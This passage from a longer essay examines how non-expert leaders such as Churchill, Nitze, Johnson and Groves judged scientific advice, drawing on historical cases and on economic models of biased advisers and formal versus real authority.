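Churchill would have got mixed results from Goldman's other tests. Blackett and Tizard had reached similar figures separately, which should have counted for a good deal. But Tizard had an old quarrel with Lindemann, and Blackett's employer, the navy, wanted some of the same aircraft to protect convoys. Nor did Tizard clearly have the better track record. R. V. Jones, a young physicist in air intelligence, recalled in *Most Secret War* (1978) that Churchill called him to a meeting with both men in June 1940 to discuss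 whether German bombers were following radio beams to their targets. Tizard was sceptical, while Lindemann, who had doubted it at first, now accepted Jones's view. British aircraft soon found the beams, confirming the view Churchill had seen Lindemann support.

Snow concluded that no government should give one scientist the power Lindemann had. Lindemann was the only scientist the leader listened to, and he worked among people who could not judge him. Snow thought this arrangement dangerous whoever the scientist was.

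Lindemann's defenders think Snow exaggerated his power. Langworth points out in *Frederick Lindemann* that Tizard, Zuckerman and Bernal all criticised the bombing figures, and that Lindemann himself had brought all three to Churchill's attention. Lindemann was also defending an existing policy, since the Air Ministry had ordered attacks on whole urban areas in February 1942, six weeks before his memorandum. Britain had few other ways to attack Germany that year. That spring the government also asked a judge, John Singleton, to assess what bombing could achieve, and he was cautious.

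Snow probably exaggerated how much one paper changed, but his warning holds up better than the defence suggests. Although the system included critics, Lindemann saw Churchill regularly and could explain away their objections, while most of them had to object in writing. In June 1940, Churchill had heard the scientists disagree in front of him and could press them on the evidence. The same approach would have suited the bombing estimate, particularly as the dispute was mostly about arithmetic.

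### Teller and the X-ray laser

In the 1980s the White House heard largely one side of a dispute at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. President Ronald Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles. One candidate was the X-ray laser, a device in which a nuclear explosion would power beams of X-rays. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his part in the hydrogen bomb, championed it. Roy Woodruff, who managed the work at Livermore, thought Teller was overselling it.

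*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, compares the two men's statements. It describes a December 1983 letter in which Teller told George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction to make the weaker claim of "solid qualitative agreement" and to explain that physicists still had to do critical experiments to find out whether a weapon was feasible. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that the correction not be sent, and Woodruff did not send it.

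A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a more powerful design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force if the missiles came into its view. Woodruff drafted another letter, judging a weapon close to this description "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

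GAO found that Woodruff and other Livermore managers had themselves made statements similar to most of those he objected to. About two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth a memorandum that called two of the three measurements an "excellent quantitative" match. He also met Keyworth, and spent about two hours going over Teller's letter with Nitze. The popular story, in which a manager silenced an honest scientist, leaves out these awkward facts. GAO did not try to determine who was right, and the Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed with each other. Congressman Fortney Stark led an effort to make GAO retract the report, but *National Lab Briefs* (The Scientist, 1989) reported that GAO stood by its conclusions.

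Still, Teller gave Nitze his claims in writing, while Woodruff left no document when he answered them. Woodruff never got to see McFarlane about the laser. Batzel's defence was that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". That is reasonable in Keyworth's case, but Nitze had been an investment banker and McFarlane a Marine officer, and neither could be expected to know how far to discount Teller's claims. Batzel said of the second letter that nothing in it violated the laws of physics and that Teller had included many qualifiers. Both points were true, but a negotiator had less reason than a physicist to be reassured by them.

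Most of Goldman's tests would have favoured Teller, who had a far greater reputation than Woodruff and a record of making weapons that worked. Agreement among Woodruff's colleagues might have helped him, but they were divided. Livermore stood to gain from enthusiasm in Washington, which would have been a reason to doubt Teller, but Woodruff worked for Livermore too. A lay official would have done better to ask whether anyone had tested Super-Excalibur. It existed mainly as theory. Experiments had begun on possible components, but nobody had tried the concept in a nuclear test. Batzel told a congressional committee in 1986 that there were no data to support the claim about the Soviet missile force.

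Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* reported his accusations, including that Batzel had demoted him to an entry-level job. The Department of Energy had already asked a former president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and a former director of Livermore to investigate. They concluded that Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves, and one of them reported that the officials did not feel misled. Both investigators knew the subject, but they came from the same small weapons-laboratory community as the people they were judging.

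The energy secretary's response made independent advice even harder to get. *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that John Herrington wanted free expression within the laboratory but cautioned scientists against airing their disputes outside it. A lay leader learns a good deal from such disputes. Teller kept his access. *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* (Heppenheimer, 1989) reported that he and Wood presented Wood's latest anti-missile weapon to Reagan at the White House in July 1988. The United States never built an X-ray laser weapon.

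### What a biased adviser can credibly say

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much a leader can learn from an adviser who always wants a bit more than the leader does. In the simplest version, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, such as the amount of support a technology deserves, and every value is equally likely. The adviser knows the number, and the leader wants to give exactly that much support. The adviser wants more by a fixed amount, called the bias, and the leader knows its size. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the leader cannot check it.

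Suppose the true value is 0.40 and the adviser's bias is 0.05, so he would like support of 0.45. If the leader believed exact figures, the adviser would report 0.45. A sensible leader would then subtract 0.05 from any figure he was given. The adviser would respond by reporting 0.50, the leader would have to subtract more, and soon the leader could learn nothing from exact figures.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can credibly use at most three messages: "low" for values up to about 0.13, "medium" from there to about 0.47, and "high" for anything above. The leader responds to each with the middle of its range, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At a true value of 0.13 the adviser wants 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30, so he doesn't mind which of the two messages he sends. He prefers to say "low" just below that point and "medium" just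 above it, and both statements are true.

For this to work, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last, so three ranges, about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 wide, fill the total width of 1 and a fourth would not fit. With a bias of 0.25 or more, a second range would have to be more than 1 wide, so only one range fits and nothing the adviser says is credible.

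"High" covers more than half of the possibilities, so the leader learns rather little from an enthusiast's praise. "Low" covers less than a seventh, so Nitze would have learned much more from a letter in which Teller called the X-ray laser disappointing than he did from the letter about the desk. Slightly biased advice is still useful, because with three messages the leader's average squared error is about a fifth of what it would be without advice.

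The model assumes that the adviser knows the truth, but Teller may have believed everything he wrote. It also assumes that the leader knows the size of the adviser's bias, which Keyworth perhaps did and Nitze probably did not. It leaves out track records, because the adviser never faces the leader again after a bad prediction. The leader also keeps the decision, whereas Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole model what happens when a boss delegates it.

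Its most serious omission is rival advisers. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second adviser, who speaks after the first. They found that consulting both always helps the leader if their biases point in opposite directions, and never helps if they point the same way. A leader who doubts one weapons laboratory should therefore be careful about asking another for a second opinion, because the two may share a bias. A sceptic with a known grudge may be more useful than a friendly colleague, which is a reason to listen to people like Tizard even when their motives are mixed.

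### Johnson and the pandemic

Boris Johnson, who had studied classics, was the British prime minister when COVID-19 arrived. He had plenty of scientific advice but struggled to use it. His main advisers were Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser and a former head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer and an epidemiologist. They chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gathered evidence from outside experts and gave ministers its agreed view.

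Vallance wrote private notes at the end of each day, which he later gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In his evidence to the inquiry (*20 November 2023*), he cautioned that these were instant reactions and that he sometimes disagreed with himself two days later. The notes are evidence of how it felt to brief Johnson, but he wrote them when he was tired and was not trying to be fair.

The notes are still unflattering. After a meeting about schools in May 2020, Vallance wrote that the prime minister was "clearly bamboozled". Elsewhere he wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". The difference matters because a measure that halves a person's risk sounds impressive whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from two in a million to one in a million. In September Vallance recorded Johnson asking which line on a graph was the dark red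 one, and reacting with alarm to figures that officials had already shown him hours earlier.

Vallance was milder in person, telling the inquiry that Johnson had given up science at 15 and that advisers often had to repeat things. He also described a call with science advisers from across Europe, one of whom complained that his country's leader could not follow exponential curves. Everyone on the call laughed because they all had the same problem with their own leaders.

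The most important mathematics in early 2020 was simple. On 25 January the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse emailed two colleagues a forecast based on the World Health Organization's central estimates. He expected about half the British population to catch the virus in a year or so, deaths from all causes to double, and the health service to be completely overwhelmed. He said his undergraduates could do the sum with a pocket calculator. Vallance replied at the inquiry that nobody yet knew whether China would contain the virus, as countries had contained SARS. That was a fair point in January, but it weakened each week.

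By 12 March 2020 the UK had reported 590 cases of Covid-19 and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 22 November 2023 that people could not grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every six days, 590 become about 6,700 in three weeks. If they double every three days, they become about 75,000. A leader can do this calculation without knowing any epidemiology, but 590 cases look manageable to a leader who hasn't done it.

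Johnson's advisers made mistakes about growth as well. In mid-March SAGE was still working with a doubling time of five or six days. The blog julesandjames (2023), which is critical of SAGE, points out that the committee's minutes did not record the correction to three days until 23 March, the day Johnson announced a lockdown. Johnson could have understood every graph and still have been given the wrong growth rate. Vallance told the inquiry that it had been an error to think the restrictions could be timed precisely, and that the lesson was to "go early".

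But he could have asked about hospital beds. The policy was meant to stop the health service from being overwhelmed, so someone had to know how many patients it could take. Vallance said that the modellers had great difficulty getting those numbers in February. By 9 March officials had produced a graph showing the expected number of patients rising far above the number of beds. Vallance said the modellers needed more detail to work out when to act, but he agreed that anyone could see the basic problem. Downing Street had assurances instead of such figures. The inquiry found that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said his department was managing the crisis effectively, and that this proved unjustified. Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represented bereaved families, quotes this finding in *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*.

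The inquiry published its report on these decisions in November 2025. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the response of all four British governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She found that the failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). She also blamed a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government for making good advice and decisions harder to get (Markson, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). Her criticism extended to the advisers, and the BBC reported her finding that Whitty was wrong to think Britain should wait for the World Health Organization to accept that there was a pandemic before abandoning containment.

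Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, was more positive about SAGE itself, judging that it gave high-quality advice under intense pressure. She quotes Johnson's view that Vallance and Whitty presented the science in the way most useful to politicians. But SAGE gave ministers a consensus, which made it hard for them to see where its members disagreed. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, complained that her ministers could not question its participants directly, and set up a Scottish group partly for this reason. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces another of the inquiry's criticisms, that SAGE recruited people through existing networks and professional connections. By Goldman's reasoning, this should make a leader wonder how independent the members' agreement was.

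Johnson did hear rival experts once, with poor results. On 20 September 2020 he met a group that included Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist who opposed general lockdowns, and John Edmunds, a SAGE modeller who wanted tighter restrictions. The next day SAGE put a short lockdown at the top of its list of options. Johnson chose lighter measures, but England still began a four-week lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry blamed weak restrictions and Johnson's "oscillation" for letting the virus spread in the meantime.

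The meeting suggests that a leader who hears both sides needs some way to decide between them, though one meeting cannot show whether hearing both made things worse. Track records would have helped. In March, Gupta's group had published a model in which half the country or more might already have been infected. By August an antibody survey had put the figure for England at about 6 per cent, although Gupta argued that such tests missed some people who were immune. SAGE had also been wrong about doubling times. Johnson could have asked both sides how many people would be in hospital with the virus in four weeks if he did nothing, and asked again a fortnight later.

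### The least a leader has to know

The questions that would have most helped Churchill, Nitze and Johnson avoid their failures required arithmetic, some feeling for evidence and a willingness to make experts uncomfortable, but not a science degree.

A leader needs a sense of orders of magnitude. Lindemann's critics said that he was wrong by a factor of five or six, and a leader who can follow a multiplication can find out which numbers they disputed and why, rather than having to choose a side by reputation. Growth rates need separate attention because most people's intuitions about them are bad. It is useful to ask for the doubling time, the evidence for it, and what happens if it is half as long.

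The uncertainty in a claim is harder to judge. A leader has to distinguish results that someone has measured from those that someone has calculated and those that nobody has ruled out. Teller's letters mixed all three. A physicist would read phrases such as "in principle" as honest signals of uncertainty, but an inexperienced reader could take them as caution about details. A leader can ask an adviser to replace such phrases with odds and a date. The answer will be rough, but it can be publicly proved wrong, which gives the next leader a track record to check.

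The leader also has to be able to use each of two experts to test the other's advice. This takes less than the interactional expertise that Collins acquired among physicists, though a little of that helps. It works best when the experts have opposite leanings and neither reports to the other. The leader can ask each to state the other's best argument, then find out whether they disagree about the facts, what the facts imply or how much risk to accept. It also helps to ask what result would change their minds, as with the critical mass of uranium. Both should leave their answers in writing, which Woodruff did not do when he left Nitze's office.

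Staff with the relevant training can weigh some of the advice for a busy leader. A review that Vallance commissioned before the pandemic found that only 10 per cent of recruits to the fast stream, the civil service's scheme for future senior officials, had degrees in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or medicine. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that government therefore lacked a good "receiving system" for science. The government has since set a target of 50 per cent. But leaders still have to choose these staff, and a leader who cannot judge the science may not be able to judge a candidate's scientific ability either.

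## Appointing a head and dividing authority with the technical director

In the autumn of 1942 Leslie Groves needed a physicist to lead the design of the atomic bomb. He could not judge the physics of the candidates or of the other physicists he had to persuade to work for him.

The Army had put Groves in charge that September. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, his authority covered the science, construction, production, security, intelligence about the enemy and planning for the bomb's use. In an introduction to Groves's memoir, excerpted in the blog Isegoria's *He very often managed to ignore complexity* (2025), Edward Teller recalls that Vannevar Bush doubted Groves had the tact for the job. Groves delayed taking active charge until he became a brigadier general, because he thought nobody respected rank more than academics did.

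### Groves at the blackboard

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* records what Groves told the journalist Stephane Groueff in 1965 about his first visit to the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Groves asked how much material a bomb would need, and the physicists took him through the equations on a blackboard, with three Nobel laureates in the room. He noticed that ten to the minus six became ten to the minus five from one line to the next, and wondered whether they were testing him. When he asked about it, the man at the board said it was an error and rubbed it out.

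Groves then asked how accurate the answer was. As an engineer he expected to hear 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him it was good to a factor of ten. A factory designed to supply three bombs a month might therefore supply three in ten months, or thirty in one month. He compared it to asking a caterer to prepare for a wedding with between ten and a thousand guests.

Groves could catch the slip on the blackboard with school mathematics, but he needed his years in construction to see what the factor of ten meant for the project. A year earlier, Arthur Compton's committee had dismissed much the same uncertainty as unimportant. That was right for the decision to start, but Groves had to order the factory, and for that the uncertainty mattered a great deal.

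Groves also told the physicists that he had spent ten years in formal education after entering college, which must be worth about two PhDs. As he remembered it, nobody questioned his education again. According to Groueff's history of the project (1967), Leo Szilard asked his colleagues after Groves left how they could work with such people. Groves had expected trouble from Szilard, having heard that he wanted a committee of scientists to replace Bush and his deputy, James Conant, the president of Harvard. Groves told these stories more than twenty years later, and most of them flatter him, so they deserve some caution. But he did get decisions. By his account, the laboratory had five schemes for cooling its reactors when he arrived and two by lunchtime.

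### The choice of Oppenheimer

The Army had given Groves the job of building and running factories. He soon worried that he would finish them and find that nobody knew how to make a bomb, so he proposed a separate laboratory to design one. Bush and Conant agreed to the laboratory but did not like his choice of director.

Groves would have been happy to appoint Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who was developing one method of separating uranium. In a memoir passage reproduced in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), Groves calls the post a job for an experimental physicist and says Lawrence could certainly have done it. But he thought the separation work would collapse without Lawrence. That left J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was already leading the theoretical study of the bomb under Compton.

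There were many objections to appointing Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos. He was a theorist with almost no management experience. He had no Nobel Prize, although the heads of the three main laboratories all had one and many scientists thought the new director should too. Security officers would not clear him because of his past associations with communists. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalls that Bush, Conant, Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey all disapproved, Compton and Urey only mildly. Compton went along with the appointment because he thought he could take over towards the end if necessary. Lawrence thought the whole laboratory was premature because he believed thirty scientists could design the bomb in three months. Conant sent Groves a telegram asking him to wait.

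Groves had talked to Oppenheimer several times, once for about two hours on a train. He was impressed by how much Oppenheimer grasped, and by his having learned Sanskrit for fun. He was also appalled by how little Oppenheimer knew about industry, government or military history, but he had found most professors equally ignorant. Groves told Groueff that Oppenheimer was not "ideally suited" for the job, but when he asked Bush and Conant whether they knew anyone better, they had no one to suggest.

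Groves read the original security evidence on Oppenheimer himself rather than the security officers' conclusions. On 20 July 1943 he ordered the officers to clear Oppenheimer without delay, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

Other experts' appraisals, one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, counted against Oppenheimer. Groves gave Oppenheimer's lack of a Nobel Prize less weight than the scientists did, partly because he understood that few went to theorists. He could rely on Compton for the physics, and Compton had already trusted Oppenheimer with the theory. Groves had to judge for himself whether Oppenheimer could run a laboratory, and the physicists had no special advantage on that question over a general who had managed large organisations for years.

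Groves's appointment of Oppenheimer worked so well that it can make Groves seem to have had more foresight than he claimed. Crease points out in *The many roads to leadership* that Oppenheimer did less well as peacetime director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he could not even persuade the historians and mathematicians to eat lunch together. The institute had old quarrels and no urgent common purpose.

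### Dividing the work at Los Alamos

Groves first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, and Oppenheimer accepted this. *Oppenheimer and Groves*, a chapter of a history of the project, describes how Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected when Oppenheimer tried to recruit them from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They thought a military environment was unsuited to research, and scientists generally feared that a chain of command would make poor scientific decisions. At Oppenheimer's request, Groves and Conant wrote a letter that put Oppenheimer in charge of all the scientific work and the Army in charge of the post and its security. The laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never took it over.

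Teller, who later had bitter differences with Oppenheimer, wrote that Oppenheimer knew in detail the research going on in every part of the laboratory. Groves could not have known it in that detail, so he needed another way to find out what was happening. Conant suggested that he and Richard Tolman, a dean at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), become Groves's scientific advisers. In the museum's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview*, Groves says he used them less for advice than for investigation. If a chemical process at the Oak Ridge plants was in trouble, Conant, a chemist, might spend three or four days in one small section. Tolman could sit through two or three days of meetings at Los Alamos. Their standing also helped, because Tolman had been something of a mentor to Oppenheimer and Groves suspected that many of the scientists hoped for a post at Harvard, where Conant was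 president.

Conant also translated scientists' language for Groves. Teller describes a long interrogation in Groves's office after an explosion at a plant. A colonel asked whether all the uranium-235 atoms might gather at one end of the apparatus by chance and explode. Teller answered that this was possible, but only as likely as all the air in the room collecting under the table and suffocating them. Groves sat up and pointed out that Teller had said it was possible. Conant explained that Dr Teller meant it was really quite impossible. Groves had taken a physicist's use of "possible" for a practical warning, and a lay leader may not notice this kind of misunderstanding without someone like Conant in the room.

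### Compartmentalisation

Groves wanted each person to know what his own job required and nothing more, a rule he called compartmentalisation. In his memoir he described it as the heart of security and said it also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". For context, Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial, but as only one of many critical parts of the project.

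Many scientists hated the rule. *Leo Szilard*, a profile from the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), says that it forbade discussion beyond a person's limited responsibilities, and that Szilard openly opposed it. He also believed that scientists should lead the project. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter to the attorney general that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him. Groves had mistaken a man who disagreed with him about management for a security risk, and Compton, who understood Szilard's value to the project, had to send a hasty telegram to stop the letter.

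The rule could also be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that Emilio Segrè, visiting Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, found workers handling uranium solutions without knowing that the solutions could start a chain reaction. Water slows neutrons down, so enriched uranium is dangerous in much smaller amounts in solution than as dry metal. The workers could not have guessed this, because nobody had told them what the material was for. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there knew how the process worked, and the Army gave way.

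At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole problem at a regular colloquium. Groves's fears about this were reasonable, as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union.

Compartmentalisation also affected the balance of authority. Groves told Percival Keith, who led the design of one of the uranium plants, that he, unlike Keith, knew the overall picture. A head who controls what each specialist can see has a kind of expertise that none of them can match, though it comes partly from that control.

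### NASA and Operation Warp Speed

According to W. Henry Lambright's biography of James Webb, *Powering Apollo* (1995), Webb told President Kennedy in 1961 that a scientist or engineer ought to run NASA, and Kennedy replied that he wanted someone who understood policy. Webb kept Hugh Dryden, a physicist who had run NASA's predecessor, as his deputy. Robert Seamans, an engineer trained at MIT, managed the agency's daily work. The three made the main decisions together, and Webb handled Congress and the White House.

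Webb's background helped him estimate Apollo's cost more accurately than the engineers did. They expected reaching the Moon to cost roughly $10 billion to $12 billion, but Webb knew how government programmes tended to go and raised the figure to about $20 billion. Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion.

The arrangement's weakness was that Webb knew only what his colleagues told him about the engineering. Dryden died in December 1965. That same month Samuel Phillips, who ran Apollo, sent the spacecraft's main contractor a harsh criticism of its work. Webb first heard of the criticism from Senator Walter Mondale, at a public hearing after a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts in January 1967. He felt let down by his own managers and began to build separate sources of information.

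In Operation Warp Speed, General Gustave Perna and Moncef Slaoui divided the work by subject. Slaoui, an immunologist, led on which vaccines to back, and Perna led on supplies and distribution. Slaoui had financial interests from his long career in the industry, and critics objected that the government had hired him as a contractor, which exempted him from some of the disclosure rules for federal employees. Perna ran into trouble on a question that involved both vaccines and distribution. In December 2020 he promised the states more doses than they received, then apologised publicly and took all the blame. Perna, a logistics specialist, had counted finished doses as ready to ship, as most finished goods are, but vaccines must first pass final quality control.

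### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A leader with formal authority can always overrule a specialist. But a leader who knows much less than the specialist will usually approve whatever the specialist proposes, for fear of choosing something worse, and this gives the specialist real authority.

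Groves's own superiors gradually left decisions to him. A Military Policy Committee of Bush, Conant and senior officers supervised him, and he wrote its minutes. At first the minutes listed the committee's decisions. Over time they began to include decisions that Groves reported to the committee, and by the last few meetings they listed little else. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked for no reports. Groves found this convenient but thought it a mistake, and said that in Marshall's place he would have demanded them.

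The economists' less obvious claim is that a leader can sometimes lose by knowing more. An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that the best available choice is worth 1 to the leader. With probability E the leader learns enough to identify it and orders it. Otherwise the leader approves the specialist's proposal, which is worth 0.6 to the leader on average because the two want somewhat different things. But the specialist has a proposal only with probability e, which depends on how hard she works. The leader can therefore expect

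E + (1 − E) × e × 0.6

The specialist's work makes a difference only when the leader does not know enough to overrule her, which happens with probability 1 − E. If getting her way is worth 1 to her and effort costs her e²/2, her best choice is e = 1 − E. The leader's payoff becomes

E + 0.6(1 − E)²

A leader who knows nothing gets a payoff of 0.6, because the specialist works as hard as she can and the leader accepts the result. As the leader's expertise, E, rises, the payoff first falls to a low of about 0.58 when E is 1/6, then returns to 0.6 when E is 1/3. The leader is better off than one who knows nothing only when E is above 1/3.

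The dip is small and depends mainly on the assumption that the specialist works less hard when the leader is likely to overrule her. If she worked at full effort regardless, the payoff would be E + 0.6(1 − E), which rises steadily. The dip also requires the specialist to be fairly well aligned with the leader. If her choice were worth less than half of the leader's best, any increase in E would help. If it were worth 0.9, E would have to exceed about 0.89 for the leader to do better than one who knew nothing. The example also treats the leader's knowledge as free and always correct, and assumes that the specialist does not respond to money. It leaves out the knowledge that Groves needed most, which was how to pick a good specialist.

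Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as doing the job badly, so more checking makes people work better. Inspecting welds is monitoring, but redesigning the pipework risks discouraging the designer, and a technically minded manager can do both in the same visit.

They also point out that an overloaded leader has less time to interfere, which encourages initiative. Groves's bargain with Keith fits this fairly well. He promised Keith a completely free hand but warned that, since the government was paying, he would interfere as much as he had time for. Keith would never have to wait for a decision, because he could make it himself if Groves was away. But Groves kept some decisions that he understood better than Keith did. Keith pleaded for the contract to build the plant as well as design it, but Groves had seen Keith's firm at work on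 a construction site and gave the contract to another company.

### Rickover at Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover thought a head who depended on other people's technical judgement was not in charge. "The man in charge must concern himself with details," he said in *Doing a Job*, a talk at Columbia University in 1982. He argued that subordinates would not take details seriously if their boss did not, and reckoned he spent about 99 per cent of his time on matters that others might call petty. He did not believe management courses could teach people how to do a job. He also thought managers who moved on every few years, as naval officers normally did, could not do complex work.

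His methods followed from this. He interviewed every officer who wanted to join the nuclear programme. His representatives at shipyards and manufacturers' plants had to report problems directly to him in plain English. He read copies of his staff's draft letters every day. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he could request something in one post and approve it in the other. His formal authority matched his real authority about as closely as is possible in a government programme.

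Rickover trained as an electrical engineer. He learned about reactors in his mid-forties, when the Navy sent him to Oak Ridge in 1946, and he relied on physicists and on the laboratories of Westinghouse and General Electric for much of the design. He had no record of original research in nuclear physics, but he knew enough engineering to keep learning, and he stayed in the job for more than thirty years, far longer than Groves or Webb. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955. The Navy says that none of its reactors has had an accident that released radioactivity harmful to people or the environment.

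Rickover's authority also had considerable drawbacks. *Rickover* (1982), Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen's biography, describes how he designed interviews to humiliate candidates and used his allies in Congress to outlast the admirals who were supposed to command him. His control over reactors gave him great influence over which submarines the Navy could build, and rival ideas had trouble getting a hearing. His mastery of detail was also limited to his own system. When USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the court of inquiry thought that a pipe outside the reactor plant had probably failed. Rickover told Congress that this showed how badly the rest of the Navy controlled its work. But the reactor had probably shut down as well, and his office later shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor.

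It is hard to tell how much the arrangement depended on Admiral Rickover, but its continuation after he retired in 1982 suggests that it did not depend on him entirely. That year, President Reagan signed an order that kept the combined post and gave each new director an eight-year term.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Roy Schwitters knew the science of his programme far better than Groves or Webb knew theirs. He was a Harvard particle physicist who had helped to lead a big experiment at Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago. In 1989 he became director of the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned underground ring of magnets in Texas, 87 kilometres around, that would collide protons at about twenty times the energy of Fermilab's machine.

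Choosing a physicist was normal. Eggleton (2018) notes in *The Limitations of the Conceptual Framework of the Heterogeneous Engineer for Leadership* that the managers of very large scientific projects generally come from within the discipline. Physicists had built Fermilab, and they later built the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva.

The Reagan administration approved the project in 1987 at an estimated $4.4 billion. By early 1991 the estimate had risen to $8.25 billion, partly because the machine was redesigned after new calculations suggested that the beams would not be stable enough in the original magnets. The physicists could have saved money by accepting lower energy, but they feared that a weaker machine might miss what they were looking for. Then the Clinton administration extended the schedule, and by 1993 the estimate was above $10 billion. Congress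 cancelled the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

By then the laboratory and the Department of Energy had been fighting for years. James Watkins, energy secretary from 1989 to 1993, was a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover. He put his own project office on the site and brought in people used to military contracts. They wanted formal systems for tracking cost and schedule, and the physicists, who had built earlier accelerators with much lighter supervision, resented the paperwork. In February 1993 the General Accounting Office reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that the laboratory still lacked a fully working system to show by how much. Schwitters complained to the New York Times that the project was becoming a victim of "the revenge of the C students".

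The physicists also quarrelled with one another. The Caltech Archives oral history *Gary H. Sanders* records trouble between Schwitters and Samuel Ting, a Nobel laureate who wanted to build one of the detectors. Ting's project failed, and two other physicists, Barry Barish and Gary Sanders, took over what remained of it.

One explanation of the failure is that scientists should not run construction projects of this size. Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb give a more careful version in their history, *Tunnel Visions* (2015). They blame a combination of causes, including the leap in scale from earlier machines, the choice of a new site rather than Fermilab with its experienced staff, and the clash between physicists and managers from the military world. In their account, the managers the department brought in did not solve the problem either, and some made the physicists feel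 they had lost control of their own laboratory.

The historian Daniel Kevles puts more weight on politics. The end of the Cold War had removed much of Congress's reason to pay for American leadership in particle physics. Many new members arrived in 1993 promising to cut the deficit. The government had counted on other countries for about a fifth of the cost, but almost none of that money came. Physicists in other fields told Congress that the project's funding would do more good elsewhere.

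The space station had also run far over its early estimates, and NASA had launched none of it. In June 1993 it survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote, and a day later the House voted heavily against the collider. Since a programme with similar problems survived, bad management can hardly be the whole explanation for the collider's defeat. The station had foreign partners and contractors in many more states, so it could survive a bad reputation. The collider had few supporters to lose, and a director who could show Congress exactly where the money was going might have kept a few more of them. Schwitters's work as a physicist had not prepared him for that part of the job, which Webb would have found familiar.

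### Directors outside their own science

In 1994 Barish and Sanders moved from the cancelled collider to the gravitational-wave project LIGO. Barish became director and Sanders project manager. Both were particle physicists who had never done research on gravitational waves.

In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), Barish said that he found people "going after each other" at LIGO and began by moving some of them out. He also decided that the project had chosen the wrong laser. LIGO's scientists were used to green gas lasers, whose light they could see as they lined up mirrors on a laboratory bench. The most promising solid-state lasers gave off invisible infrared light. This did not bother Barish, who had spent his career working with invisible particle beams, and he thought solid-state technology was improving faster. He then asked three of the world's leading laser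 groups, in Germany, Australia and the United States, to join the project.

Collins and Sanders analysed this kind of decision in 2007, using interviews with two directors of large scientific projects. They concluded that the directors relied on interactional expertise in the new field and referred expertise from their earlier work, and suggested that the same might be true of management in general.

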